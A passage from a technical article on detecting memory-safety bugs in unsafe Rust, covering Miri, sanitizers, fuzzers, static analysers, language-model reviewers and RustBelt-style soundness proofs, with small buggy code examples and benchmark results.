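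Safe Haskell, an optional mode of the main Haskell compiler GHC since 2011, restricts these hatches. A module marked `Safe` can't import `unsafePerformIO` or `unsafeCoerce`. It can import only modules that the compiler has checked in the same way or that their developers have declared `Trustworthy`. A `Trustworthy` module may use the hatches internally, much like a safe Rust function with an unsafe block. With the option `-fpackage-trust`, the compiler accepts such a declaration only from packages the user has chosen to trust.

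Safe Haskell mainly protects pure code. A `Safe` module can still import `peek` and `poke`, which read and write memory at any address, because both are `IO` actions. It can also call C functions if it declares them as `IO`. To rule out memory corruption, a reviewer therefore also has to check the module's `IO` actions.

Unlike Java's virtual machine, Haskell programs normally keep no type information at run time that could catch a type checker's mistake. Before GHC 7.8, released in 2014, a feature for copying trait-like implementations from one type to another could be used to convert values between incompatible types. Safe Haskell banned the feature at the time, but other modules could use it to make these conversions without calling `unsafeCoerce`.

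### What marking a hatch achieves

The history of C# suggests that unsafe code is reliably marked only when marking it is compulsory. From early on, C# had an `unsafe` keyword and banned unsafe code by default, but programmers could get around both with methods such as `Marshal.ReadByte`. Microsoft argues that under the new rules, as in Rust, a text search for the keyword will be a reasonable way to audit code. Reviewers can start from the search results, but they still need to read the safe code that the unsafe blocks rely on. In Go, a search for `unsafe` would find nothing in Jung's program, because it breaks memory safety through a data race and doesn't use an escape hatch.

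The languages also differ in how much code a developer can bar from using the hatches. Rust's `forbid(unsafe_code)` and C#'s project setting cover only the code that a team compiles under them. Java's planned restrictions will cover the entire running program, including indirect dependencies that its developer doesn't know about. But Java grants permission for native access to a whole module, which doesn't identify the dangerous lines as a keyword in the source does. A language could combine the two approaches, but none of these languages yet enforces both by default.

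## Finding errors by running the code

A search for `unsafe` only gives a reviewer a place to start reading. Another way to find errors is to run the code and check each operation as it happens. Undefined behaviour often has no visible effect, so several tools add these checks.

Miri is the most thorough of these for Rust code. Rust's developers distribute it with nightly builds of the compiler. It is an interpreter, so it runs the program step by step instead of compiling it to machine code. Rust's standard library and many popular crates run their tests in Miri whenever their code changes.

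### How Miri works

Before Rust's compiler produces machine code, it translates the source into a simpler form called MIR. Complicated constructs become plain assignments, jumps and function calls, but every value keeps its Rust type. Miri executes MIR without the compiler's usual optimisations, because they might delete a faulty operation before Miri reaches it.

Jung and colleagues explain that Miri gives each block of memory, including each local variable, a unique allocation number. For every byte in the block, Miri stores whether the program has initialised it and which threads last read and wrote it. A pointer consists of an address and a provenance, which normally includes the number of the allocation the pointer belongs to. When Miri checks aliasing, the provenance also includes the tag that Stacked Borrows or Tree Borrows uses to decide what the pointer may access.

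The following program, adapted from the same paper, contains a use-after-free:

```rust
let mut b = Box::new(7);
let p = &raw mut *b;
drop(b);
unsafe { *p = 1 };
```

1. The first line requests heap memory for an integer. Miri creates an allocation, say number 289, and marks its four bytes as initialised.
2. The second line makes a raw pointer to the integer. Miri gives `p` the same address and allocation number as the pointer in `b`.
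3. The third line frees the memory. Miri marks allocation 289 as freed and records where this happened.
4. The last line writes through `p`. Miri looks up allocation 289, finds that it no longer exists and stops the program.

The error report includes the message "alloc289 has been freed, so this pointer is dangling". It points to the faulty write and the lines that allocated and freed the memory. If the program were compiled normally, the write might go to memory that nothing else was using, and the program could finish without a visible error.

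Allocation numbers also reveal pointers that reach valid memory in a forbidden way, as in the earlier C program with three heap blocks. A Rust example from the paper calculates the distance between two local variables, `x` and `y`, and adds it to a pointer to `y`. The resulting pointer has the address of `x` but keeps the allocation number of `y`. When the program writes through it, Miri reports that the write falls nine bytes before the start of `y`.

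### What Miri found in existing crates

Jung and colleagues tried to run the tests of the 100,778 crates with the most recent downloads. After they removed crates that didn't build or had no tests, 59,136 crates with about 1.57 million tests remained. Of these tests, 70.3% passed, 22.5% failed and 7.2% timed out. A failed test may have undefined behaviour, but it may also use an operation Miri doesn't support or produce a wrong result.

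Miri reported undefined behaviour in 4,595 crates, or 7.8%. The number of separate bugs is probably lower, since a fault in one crate can appear in the tests of every crate that uses it. By default, Miri also checks for violations of Stacked Borrows, a set of rules that Rust hasn't adopted, so some of these crates may break only those rules.

The paper describes eight confirmed bugs, four of them in the standard library, and calls them anecdotal evidence. All have since been fixed. One was in `rand`, the usual crate for random numbers, which read numbers from misaligned addresses on PC processors. These processors allow such reads, as a comment in the code said, but Rust forbids them on every processor. Another was in `rkyv`, which stores and loads data. It requested memory with an alignment of 16 bytes and later freed it with an alignment of 1, although Rust requires the two to match.

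False alarms seem to be rare. An earlier project, Rustlantis, generated random Rust programs and compared their behaviour in Miri with that of the compiled versions. It found many compiler bugs but none in Miri.

Miri's main drawback is that it is slow. The researchers timed a small program that fills an array and then changes each element. Miri took about 3,000 times as long as compiled code for the smallest array and 7,000 times as long for the largest. At those rates, a test that normally takes one second would take between 50 minutes and two hours. Programmers often shorten long tests before running them in Miri.

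### Errors that depend on timing

Miri runs a multithreaded program by switching between its threads at random. It can detect a data race even if the two accesses happen at different moments. For each thread, Miri keeps a record of the latest events in other threads that must have happened before the thread's current point. When a thread takes a lock, Miri adds the record of the thread that last released the lock to the new holder's record. If a thread accesses a byte whose last write is missing from its record, nothing ordered the two accesses, so Miri reports a race and points to both lines.

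In one example, one thread writes to a global variable while another reads it. Miri found the race in about 90% of runs with different random schedules. In the other runs, the first thread can finish before the second starts, and a side effect of memory allocation can happen to order the accesses.

In another example, one thread sets `X` to 1 and then `Y` to 1. A second thread may read the new `Y` but the old `X`, because compilers and processors can reorder such writes. Miri imitates this by sometimes returning an outdated value, and the resulting error appeared in about 25% of runs. Both examples are tiny programs written to show a fault, so these rates don't predict how often Miri would catch one in a large program.

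A real bug in one of the standard library's locks was harder to trigger, appearing in about 5% of Miri's runs. Miri has an option to repeat a program with different random seeds, 64 by default. If each run independently had a 5% chance of revealing the bug, 64 runs would reveal it about 96% of the time.

Repeated runs still don't cover every possible schedule. *What's "new" in Miri (and also, there's a Miri paper!)* describes early work to combine Miri with GenMC, a tool that can go through all behaviours of a concurrent program with bounded loops. In December 2025 the combination was slow and needed a special build of Miri.

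### Sanitizers

A sanitizer is a compiler feature that inserts checks into the compiled program. AddressSanitizer, for example, marks freed memory and the areas around live blocks as forbidden, and checks each access against these marks. Valgrind, an older tool, adds checks to a program that has already been compiled.

| Tool | What it detects | Typical slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer | Out-of-bounds accesses, use-after-free | Under 10 times |
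| ThreadSanitizer | Data races | Under 10 times |
| MemorySanitizer | Uses of uninitialised memory | Under 10 times |
| Valgrind | Memory errors that remain after compilation | 20 to 50 times |
| Miri | All of these, plus violations of Rust's own rules | 3,000 to 7,000 times in one benchmark |

Sanitizers are much faster than Miri and can check Rust and C code together. But they work on LLVM's intermediate code, which no longer contains all the information in the Rust source. None of the sanitizers in the table checks aliasing, provenance or whether a value is valid for its type. In the example with `x` and `y`, the write lands in a live variable, so AddressSanitizer doesn't report it. Among these tools, only Miri detects such errors. A program can pass every sanitizer and still break when a new compiler version relies on a rule the program violates.

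Sanitizers also check only what the hardware happens to do. The crate `once_cell` had a bug in how it used a compare-and-replace operation that is allowed to fail for no apparent reason. Miri, unlike sanitizers, makes this operation fail 80% of the time, so it quickly found the bug.

Using sanitizers with Rust takes some effort. Programmers can't enable all of them at once, so they may have to build and run a program several times. *Crustify* (2026), a paper on generating Rust bindings, adds that MemorySanitizer needs its checks in every library the program uses. The Rust Project's 2026 goal *Stabilize MemorySanitizer and ThreadSanitizer Support* describes AddressSanitizer as close to official support in the stable compiler. MemorySanitizer and ThreadSanitizer still required a nightly compiler and a specially built standard library.

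### One input in four billion

Miri and the sanitizers judge only the executions that actually take place. The following function shows how much they can miss:

```rust
pub fn pick(table: &[u8; 10], key: i32) -> u8 {
    let i = (key.wrapping_abs() % 10) as usize;
    // SAFETY: i is between 0 and 9.
    unsafe { *table.get_unchecked(i) }
}
```

The function removes the sign of `key`, takes the remainder after division by 10 and uses it as an index without a bounds check. This works for every 32-bit integer except −2,147,483,648. Its positive counterpart is too large for the type, so `wrapping_abs` returns the negative number unchanged. The remainder is −8, which becomes a very large index, and the function reads outside the table.

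Tests with the keys 7 and −7 execute every line of this function and both cases of `wrapping_abs`. A coverage report would show 100%, and Miri would find nothing wrong. A million random keys would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including the key that causes the error. Miri and AddressSanitizer can both detect the error, but only if the function runs with that key.

#### Searching for inputs

Fuzzing searches for such inputs automatically. A fuzzer runs a program many times with generated data and saves any input that causes a crash. Most fuzzers for Rust start with sample inputs, change them at random and keep the variants that reach new code. The programmer supplies a harness, a short function that passes the data to the code under test. Fuzzers often run programs with AddressSanitizer, which turns many silent memory errors into crashes. Miri is too slow for typical fuzzing, but programmers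 can use it afterwards to run the inputs that a fuzzer saved.

In `pick`, the bad key reaches only code that −7 also reaches, so the fuzzer can't use coverage to tell that it is getting closer. A fuzzer that deliberately tries extreme integers would probably still find the error quickly. An arbitrary value is harder to guess. For example, a program that accepts only files beginning with a particular number will immediately reject almost all random data. Some fuzzers record the values that a program compares with its input and then try them.

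In *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks*, Paaßen and Davi (2026) compared how quickly three popular Rust fuzzers reached unsafe code in 20 projects. They ran each experiment for 24 hours and repeated it 30 times, which took 1,200 processor-days in total. No fuzzer was fastest on every project. With sample inputs, `afl.rs` was clearly faster than `cargo_fuzz` on six projects and clearly slower on two, while `honggfuzz_rs` was clearly faster than `cargo_fuzz` on eight and clearly slower on three.

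Most memory errors in Rust require running unsafe code, but running it doesn't always cause an error. In the earlier `SmallVec` example, a fuzzer could execute the unsafe line in `get` millions of times without an error if its harness never called the faulty method `grow`. The results therefore show how well the fuzzers explore a program, which is only indirect evidence of how many bugs they would find.

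A newer approach directs the search towards places where memory errors are possible. Yu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *RustGo*, cite an average of 10,197 such places per program. Their fuzzer merges places it can test together and abandons executions that can no longer reach the current target. They planted 15 memory bugs in each of 13 programs, and RustGo found them two to five times faster on average than eight other fuzzers did.

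This comparison was easier than a real search because the researchers gave the directed fuzzers the locations of the bugs and had planted the bugs in functions that an ordinary fuzzer could reach within 24 hours. Better evidence comes from real projects, where RustGo found 13 previously unknown memory bugs. Developers had confirmed ten and fixed eight.

#### Searching for programs

Even trying every input would not prove a library sound, because a fuzzer normally varies only the data, while the harness determines which functions run and in what order. The use-after-free in `ssh2` occurs only when a program calls the same method twice and then uses the first result. Tools that monitor execution will not report it unless a test or harness runs that sequence.

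Some tools also generate the calling programs. SyRust and Crabtree write programs that use a library in ways its types permit, then run them in Miri, and both have found new bugs. But Momeu and Sen point out that fuzzers that build such sequences of calls leave out crates that depend on foreign libraries. A bug in such a crate often depends on a rule that the functions' declared types don't express.

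Compiler bugs raise the same difficulty. Sim and colleagues ran Miri and AddressSanitizer on the 11 compiler bugs in their collection that can cause memory errors, and both tools detected all of them. This shows that the tools recognise such errors once they occur, but not how often the tools would find an unknown compiler bug, because the researchers used code from bug reports that was already written to trigger the problem. To find a new bug, somebody first has to come up with the right combination of language features, which has often taken years.

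Jung and colleagues state in Miri's documentation that the tool fundamentally cannot ensure that code is sound. The code is faulty if Miri reports undefined behaviour, but when it reports nothing, the programmer may still need to test more inputs, schedules or ways of calling the code.

### Code that Miri cannot interpret

Miri interprets Rust's MIR, so it can't interpret a library written in C. Its developers have to write a replacement for each foreign function they want to support. These replacements make up more than a third of Miri's source code and cover common tasks such as opening files and starting threads. As of July 2026, Miri still didn't support network connections. In the large test of crates, 21.7% failed because they needed an unsupported operation. Jung and colleagues don't expect to ever write replacements for large libraries such as OpenSSL and SQLite.

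An experimental option lets Miri call compiled C code directly on Unix systems, but the C code runs without Miri's checks. Rust code can't yet access memory that the C code allocated, and Miri stops tracking initialisation and provenance for memory that both sides share, so it can miss errors there. On Linux, an unfinished extension traces which memory the C code accesses to recover some of this information. McCormack and colleagues avoided the problem by interpreting the C code as well.

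McCormack now leads development of BorrowSanitizer, which applies the sanitizer approach to Rust's aliasing rules. According to Rust's project goal for 2026, a modified compiler marks the points where a program creates or updates a reference. The tool uses these marks to attach provenance to each pointer and checks that provenance before every access. Because it works on LLVM's intermediate code, it can also detect violations caused by C code built into the same program. The developers aim to match Miri's detection of aliasing errors with much lower overhead, but as of November 2026 *Crustify* still described the tool as under development.

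## Finding errors with static analysers and language models

The function `pick` in the last section reads outside its table for only one of about four billion possible keys, so ordinary tests will almost never reveal the error. A static analyser can find it without running the code by working out what could happen for every key at once. A language model can also look for the error without a failing test, by reading the source.

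### Judging code without running it

These are the two important lines of `pick`, whose table has ten elements:

```rust
let i = (key.wrapping_abs() % 10) as usize;
unsafe { *table.get_unchecked(i) }
```

A simple analyser might keep a range of possible values for each step:

1. `key` can be any 32-bit integer, from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647.
2. `wrapping_abs` makes every value non-negative except the lowest, which it leaves unchanged. The range therefore still starts at −2,147,483,648.
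3. The remainder after division by 10 is between −9 and 9.
4. Converting a negative number to `usize` produces a very large one, so `i` may be greater than 9.

The analyser reports a possible out-of-bounds read. If the programmer replaces `wrapping_abs` with `unsigned_abs`, whose result is never negative, the remainder is between 0 and 9. The analyser can then confirm that the read is within bounds for every key.

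This technique is called abstract interpretation. It is fast because it discards detail, but this can cause false alarms. For example, `key & 7` keeps only the three lowest bits of `key`, so the result is always between 0 and 7. An analyser that has no rule for `&` must assume that the result could be any value, and will warn about a harmless read.

Conditions cause similar problems. Suppose a program initialises a variable only if `ready` is true, and later reads it only if `ready` is true. After the first condition, the analyser may record the variable as "initialised or uninitialised" without recording that this depends on `ready`. It then warns about the read, although the program is correct.

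No analyser can give the right answer for every program, so designers have to choose which mistakes to accept. Recall is the share of real bugs that a tool reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real bugs. A tool that warned about every unsafe block would have high recall but very low precision.

### Rudra and its patterns

Rudra, which Bae, Kim and colleagues published in 2021, searches for a few combinations of operations that often go wrong. The following function contains one of them:

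```rust
pub fn read_block<R: Read>(mut source: R, n: usize) -> Vec<u8> {
    let mut buffer = Vec::with_capacity(n);
    unsafe { buffer.set_len(n) };
    source.read_exact(&mut buffer).unwrap();
    buffer
}
```

The caller chooses the type `R` and therefore which implementation of `read_exact` runs. That implementation might read uninitialised bytes from the buffer, which the programmer expects it to fill first.

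Rudra looks for an unsafe operation that can leave data in an invalid state, such as `set_len`, followed by a call to code that the library's author can't know in advance. That code might panic or return incorrect values, so the search finds two of the typical mistakes described earlier: assuming that code won't panic and assuming that other people's implementations are correct. A separate check finds generic types wrongly declared `Send` or `Sync`.

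These searches are fast. Rudra scanned all of the roughly 43,000 packages then in Rust's main registry in 6.5 hours and led its developers to 264 previously unknown memory-safety bugs, including two in the standard library. But it can't find errors that don't match its patterns, such as the one in `pick`.

### UnsafeChecker

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UnsafeChecker*, follow the data through a function instead of matching patterns. Their tool works on MIR, the simplified form of Rust code that Miri also uses, and tracks three kinds of facts:

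- Ownership: which variable is responsible for freeing a piece of memory, and whether another variable also claims it.
- Validity: whether a value is live, uninitialised, moved elsewhere or already destroyed. If different paths through the code lead to different states, the tool keeps all of them.
- Layout: how large a memory block is, where in the block a pointer may point, and whether the pointer is aligned, possibly null or writable.

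One of the bugs it found was in `doubly`, a crate that provides a linked list. The method that removes the last item looked roughly like this:

```rust
pub fn pop_back(&mut self) -> Option<T> {
    if self.length == 0 { return None; }
    unsafe {
        let value = ptr::read(&(*self.last).value);
        let old_last = self.last;
        // ... update the list ...
        drop(Box::from_raw(old_last));
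        Some(value)
    }
}
```

UnsafeChecker detects the error as follows:

1. `ptr::read` copies the bytes of the value but leaves the original in place. If the value is a `String`, both copies now claim the same text on the heap, and the tool records two owners.
2. Dropping the `Box` destroys the list item and the original value inside it. The tool marks the text as destroyed for both owners.
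3. The function returns the other copy. The tool reports an error because the caller receives a string whose text Rust has already freed and will free again.

The tool checks each operation inside a function and what the function returns. The second check matters because `pop_back` may finish normally and only cause a crash later, in the caller's safe code.

#### Results on known bugs

Yin and colleagues tested four analysers on 53 known bugs from 46 RustSec notices. SafeDrop specialises in errors that occur when a program frees memory, and MirChecker mainly looks for problems such as integer overflow.

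| Tool | Bugs found (of 53) | Warnings | Correct warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnsafeChecker | 36 | 124 | 64 | 51.6% |
| Rudra | 11 | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| SafeDrop | 1 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| MirChecker | 0 | 45 | 0 | 0% |

UnsafeChecker had by far the highest recall, 67.9%, but almost half its warnings were wrong. Rudra raised no false alarms but missed 42 bugs. A programmer who has an afternoon to check warnings would probably prefer UnsafeChecker, while a team that wants to block any change that triggers a warning might prefer Rudra.

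One bug that only UnsafeChecker found was in `tracing`, a well-known crate for recording what a program does. A method saved pointers to an object's fields, called `mem::forget` on the object, and then read through the pointers. Calling `mem::forget` moves the object, so the compiler may reuse the memory where its fields were, even though the call prevents the object's clean-up code from running.

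The comparison favours UnsafeChecker because its developers chose bugs of the kinds it is designed to find. They left out data races, so Rudra got no credit for its ability to find wrong `Send` and `Sync` declarations. Only four of the 53 bugs involved duplicated ownership or pointers to freed memory, which SafeDrop is best at finding. The developers also left out bugs that depend on foreign code or on complicated relations between a type's fields. The old `VecDeque` flaw, where one function wrongly assumed that another had enlarged the buffer, would probably have been excluded for this reason.

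The older tools couldn't compile many of the original crates, so the researchers copied the faulty code into small test libraries. This made the comparison possible but removed most of the surrounding code that makes real crates hard to analyse.

#### Why it missed bugs and raised false alarms

The 17 missed bugs include all those in 14 of the 46 notices. Yin and colleagues traced the misses in these notices to four causes:

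- Seven notices required knowledge of library functions that the tool doesn't model, such as parts of `Cell` and some functions for requesting aligned memory.
- Three required more exact reasoning about numbers or loops.
- Two required the tool to track whether each element of an array was initialised. It tracks only the array as a whole.
- Two depended on something outside the function, such as how an earlier method call had changed a pointer.

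More engineering could fix the first group one function at a time. The last group is harder because any method might affect any other, and the number of possible call sequences grows quickly.

Of the 60 false alarms, 31 came from the layout facts, often because the tool could not track an index through complicated arithmetic. Another 21 came from the validity facts, as in the example with `ready`, and eight from the ownership facts.

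#### New bugs in public crates

UnsafeChecker analysed more than 100,000 crates within two days. The researchers checked its warnings for about 10,000 randomly selected crates. For each suspected bug, they tried to write a program that used only the crate's safe functions and made Miri report an error.

They confirmed 114 previously unknown bugs in 83 crates this way. Developers or RustSec's experts had acknowledged 45 and fixed 27 of these, and the other reports were waiting for a response. The most common type was out-of-bounds access (60 cases), followed by duplicated ownership (17) and misaligned access (11). The total also includes five memory leaks, three integer overflows and a division by zero, which are not undefined behaviour by themselves, so the number of soundness holes is somewhat lower than 114.

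Rudra could compile only 2,892 of the same crates. Analysers that depend on the compiler's internal code need regular updates, and Rudra's main weakness may now be its age, five years after its publication.

### Type confusion

Some analysers look for only one kind of error, such as type confusion, which occurs when unsafe code treats data of one type as an incompatible type. *TypePulse* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) studied 26 such bugs reported to RustSec and found three causes.

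The first is misalignment. For example, the random-number crate `rand_core` treated part of a byte buffer as four-byte numbers and wrote random values into it, although those bytes could start at any address.

The second is a difference in layout. The crate `prettytable-rs` converted a pointer to a `Table` into a pointer to a `TableSlice`. The two structs list fields with the same names in the same order, but Rust may lay the structs out differently in memory. In one test, a table with a single row appeared to have 93,825,009,397,280 rows after the conversion, so printing it could crash the program.

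The third cause, which the paper calls "mismatched scope", includes conversions that let a program create invalid values or change data it is only allowed to read. One library had a safe method that let callers edit any value of certain types as plain bytes. These types included references, so safe code could overwrite the address inside a reference with any number.

TypePulse first collects all pointer conversions in a crate. For generic code, it works out which types the trait bounds allow, since a conversion may be correct for integers but wrong for references. It then checks whether the program can use the converted pointer and whether the programmer has added a check that prevents the error.

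TypePulse found all 26 known bugs. In the 3,000 most popular packages, it led the researchers to 71 new ones, of which developers had confirmed 32 by the time of publication. The 71 new bugs are more than twice the 32 type-confusion reports that RustSec had received in the previous five years, six of which turned out to concern other kinds of memory error.

*Rusted Types* (Zhuang, Meng and Lyu, 2026) describes a similar analyser, DeRust, which follows a converted value until the program uses it in a harmful way. In one example, unsafe code treats a byte containing 6 as a Boolean. The program takes the "false" branch even though the byte isn't 0, probably because the compiled code looks only at the lowest bit, which is 0.

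DeRust found all 29 real bugs and all 60 artificial ones in its test sets. In the 1,000 most-downloaded packages, it found 54 new bugs, more than twice as many per package as TypePulse found, and developers confirmed 42 of them. The difference doesn't show that DeRust is better, because the two studies define type confusion differently and the most popular packages may contain more unsafe code. But it does show that two tools with perfect scores on known bugs can produce quite different results on new code.

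### Language models that check safety contracts

A conventional analyser needs a programmed rule for each function it analyses, so UnsafeChecker missed bugs involving library functions it had no rules for. These rules are often already written in English in the "Safety" sections of the documentation, and language models can read both this text and the code.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Safe4U*, used language models to check safe functions that call unsafe ones. This example is adapted from their paper:

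```rust
pub fn get(&self, i: isize) -> Option<&T> {
    if i >= 0 {
        Some(unsafe { self.items.get_unchecked(i) })
    } else {
        None
    }
}
```

In this example, the contract of `get_unchecked` requires the index to be non-negative and less than the length. The function `get` checks the first condition but not the second, so it is unsound. Safe4U would check it in three steps:

1. A static analyser collects the code that the model needs, along with the documentation of `get_unchecked`.
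2. The model splits the documentation into separate conditions and assigns each to one of 16 types. Both conditions here concern relations between numbers.
3. For each condition, the model receives examples of how programmers usually satisfy that type and decides whether the function does so. If any condition fails, Safe4U reports the function as unsound.

The examples in the third step are meant to reduce mistakes. Without them, models often treated a condition as unmet unless the code checked it explicitly. This causes false alarms, because a function that calculates an index as the remainder after division by the length doesn't need to compare the index with the length afterwards. The researchers collected 34 such ways of satisfying a contract from the standard library and 500 popular crates.

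Safe4U recognised nine of 11 unsound functions from the CVE catalogue. In a scan of 2,849 safe functions from the most-downloaded crates, it found 22 new unsound ones, and developers confirmed and fixed 16 of them. The 11 known cases are too few to measure recall reliably, since two more misses would have reduced it from 82% to 64%. For larger tests, the researchers had to simulate unsound functions using functions that programmers had correctly marked `unsafe`.

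Safe4U also depends on complete documentation, which even the standard library doesn't always have. It starts from functions that contain unsafe calls, but in the earlier `SmallVec` example, the faulty method `grow` contains none. To find that bug, the model's check of `get` would have to account for another method changing the length.

Some developers already use AI for large-scale reviews of unsafe code. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026) is an AI-generated report on the Rust version of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Two classifiers separately answered three questions about each use of unsafe code they examined, and an adjudicator settled disagreements by checking the code. The audit proposes first repairing safe functions that are already unsound, then replacing about 9,300 uses of unsafe code with safe code, which would leave about 4,000. It advises readers to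 trust its numbers less where the classifiers often disagreed. That is sensible, but high agreement doesn't guarantee high precision, because two classifiers can make the same mistake.

### Anthropic's test of four methods

Anthropic's December 2026 study compared ways to use language models on logic bugs, where a program breaks a rule specific to its purpose. Such a bug may produce a wrong result without a crash or any other obvious sign. The researchers tested these four methods:

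- Agentic code review: the model reads the source and looks for errors.
- Informal correctness proofs: the model tries to argue that the code is correct, and investigates any step where the argument fails.
- Assisted fuzzing: the model helps a fuzzer search for inputs that break a rule.
- Symbolic execution: the model works with an engine that represents inputs as unknowns, like the variables in an equation, and calculates which values would lead to an error.

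The test used 21 bugs that had become public between 2016 and 2026. As Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS*, the model received the faulty source code but not the correction. It had to produce an input for which the faulty and corrected versions gave different results. In half the trials, the researchers also told it which rule the program broke. These are the results for Claude Mythos 5:

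| Method | Found from source alone | Found when given the broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |

In the last case, the model actually found 13 bugs by reading the code, but the engine could confirm only two.

The choice of model made a large difference. When nine models reviewed code without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Results from older models may therefore be weak evidence of what current ones can do.

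These scores measure only recall. The model had three attempts at each bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per attempt, and the researchers counted the bug as found if any input worked. Wrong inputs did not lower the score, but a developer who received 1,000 wrong bug reports would soon stop reading them.

#### What carries over to soundness holes

Eight of the 21 bugs were in image-png, a Rust library for reading and writing PNG images. Nine were in the database SQLite, and the other four were in the compression libraries zstd (three) and Brotli (one). SQLite and the standard versions of zstd and Brotli are written in C. All the bugs made a program produce wrong output. A sound Rust library can also produce wrong output, so the test didn't directly measure how well models find soundness holes.

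The benefit of knowing the rule probably carries over to finding soundness holes. The general rule, that safe code must not cause undefined behaviour, is already known, and safety contracts state many of the specific rules. Code review found 20 bugs when the model was given the rule, up from 11 without it, which suggests that better "Safety" sections would help AI reviewers as well as people. But much unsafe code relies on conditions that nobody has written down, and there the model has to infer the rule.

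The poor result for fuzzing probably doesn't apply to memory errors. A fuzzer needs a sign that something has gone wrong, and logic bugs often produce none. Miri and the sanitizers provide that sign for memory errors. They also let a model check a suspected error by writing a program that uses the library, as the agents in the study of foreign-language bindings did.

The same research also provides some direct evidence, because it led Claude to the seven-year-old compiler bug in issue 160525. Claude had no list of known bugs to match against, and a short program could confirm the error. But nobody knows how many similar holes Claude missed.

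### False alarms from language models

The reported precision of language models varies widely. The company ZeroPath tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 435 C functions with known vulnerabilities. With good instructions and tools, the model found up to a quarter of them, but it also raised many false alarms and gave different answers in different runs. ZeroPath, which sells bug-finding software that builds such models into larger systems, concluded that companies need systems of this kind.

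A larger project with a newer model had much better results. Anthropic used Claude Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic and six outside security firms reviewed 1,752 that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed over 90% as valid, but agreed with the severity rating in only a little over 62% of cases. These bugs were previously unknown, although they weren't specifically in Rust.

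This review did not cover more than 21,000 of the findings, and those with lower ratings may contain a different share of false alarms. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes 27 findings in more detail. The model gave 14 of them the wrong severity, rating 13 of those too high. How dangerous a bug is often depends on how people use the software, which the source code doesn't show.

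### Why scores on known bugs can mislead

A tool's recall on known bugs may be very different from its recall on bugs that nobody has found. One reason is that if people and older tools mostly find easy bugs, the remaining bugs will be harder on average. Microsoft recently found bugs in Rust's standard library, which experts and earlier tools had examined for years, and this suggests that some bugs are hard to find.

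Researchers may also design a tool around the bugs they later use to test it. Chen, He and colleagues derived TypePulse's three categories from 26 bugs, then tested the tool on the same bugs, and it found all of them. This shows that the tool works as intended, but not that its categories cover all type confusion in Rust. Similarly, a language model's training data may include descriptions of a bug or its fix. To check for this, Anthropic's researchers asked each model about the 21 bugs without showing it the source code.

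A tool's precision can also be lower on real code than in a test, because bugs are much rarer in real code. For example, a hypothetical tool might detect 90% of unsound functions and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones. In a test with 100 functions of each kind, it would report 90 real bugs and five false ones, for a precision of 95%. If it scanned 2,849 functions of which 22 were unsound, the number that Safe4U found, it would report about 20 real bugs and 141 false ones at the same rates, for a precision of 12%.

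UnsafeChecker may also have been less precise on public crates than on its test set. On the test set, its precision was 51.6%, and it gave almost two correct warnings for each bug it found. On the selection of public crates, it issued 1,736 distinct warnings, which led to 114 confirmed bugs. If the ratio of correct warnings to bugs was the same there, about 200 of the warnings, or 12%, were correct. This estimate is rough because the researchers did not classify every warning and may have failed to write a demonstration for some real bugs.

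Reviewers can measure precision on new code by checking a random sample of warnings. Recall is harder to measure because nobody knows the total number of bugs. Reviewers can estimate that total by running two tools separately on the same code and comparing their findings. If the first tool finds 40 bugs, the second finds 30 and they have 12 in common, the second tool found 12 of the first tool's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all bugs, the total is about 100. But tools tend to find the same easy bugs, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

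## Proofs about unsafe code and records of who reviewed it

A static analyser can miss bugs, but a proof can rule out certain errors for every input, and sometimes for every program that uses a library. In formal verification, people or AI systems write such proofs so that a computer can check them. Most Rust packages have no such proof, so some teams also record which packages someone has reviewed.

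### Proving a library sound

A library is sound only if no safe program can cause undefined behaviour through it, and nobody can check every safe program individually. RustBelt, which Ralf Jung and colleagues published in 2018, solves this by giving every type a precise meaning and then proving that each public function respects the meanings of the types it uses.

To the compiler, the earlier `SmallVec` is an array of eight bytes and a number called `len`. Its meaning adds a condition, that `len` is at most 8. The proof takes each function in turn:

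1. `new` returns a vector whose `len` is 0, so the condition holds.
2. `push` may assume that `len` is at most 8 when it starts. It panics if `len` is 8 and otherwise adds one, so the condition still holds afterwards.
3. `get` may make the same assumption. It reads only at an index below `len`, which must therefore be inside the array.

The faulty method `grow` has no such proof, because `grow(100)` can turn a valid vector into one whose `len` is 100. The method contains no unsafe code, but the proof has to cover every function that can change the private fields.

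A function respects its types if, given valid arguments, it causes no undefined behaviour and any result it returns is valid. RustBelt proves once that Rust's typing rules guarantee this for safe code. Each library with unsafe code then needs only a proof that its own functions respect their types, and any safe program that combines proved libraries is free of undefined behaviour.

Types also have a separate meaning for data behind a shared reference. An integer's shared meaning allows only reading, while a `Cell`'s allows changes, but only from one thread. One can then prove that a type is `Send` by showing that its ordinary meaning stays the same on another thread, or that it is `Sync` by showing the same for its shared meaning.

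Jung and colleagues used this method to prove several standard types sound, including `Cell`, `RefCell`, `Rc` and `Mutex`. They also found that Rust wrongly treated the guard of a locked `Mutex` as `Sync` even when the data inside the `Mutex` was not, so two threads could share a guard for a `Cell` and cause a data race.

RustBelt's theorem applies to a simplified language, and the researchers translated the libraries into it by hand. That language leaves out traits, clean-up after a panic, and the implied bounds behind issue 25860. It also has no aliasing rules like those of Stacked Borrows. The original version of RustBelt assumed that all threads see atomic operations in the same order. A 2020 extension removed that assumption and revealed a data race in `Arc`.

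Some of these gaps matter in practice. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) describes three patterns behind the standard-library bugs it reports, and two of them are panics and badly behaved trait implementations.

### Checking one function automatically

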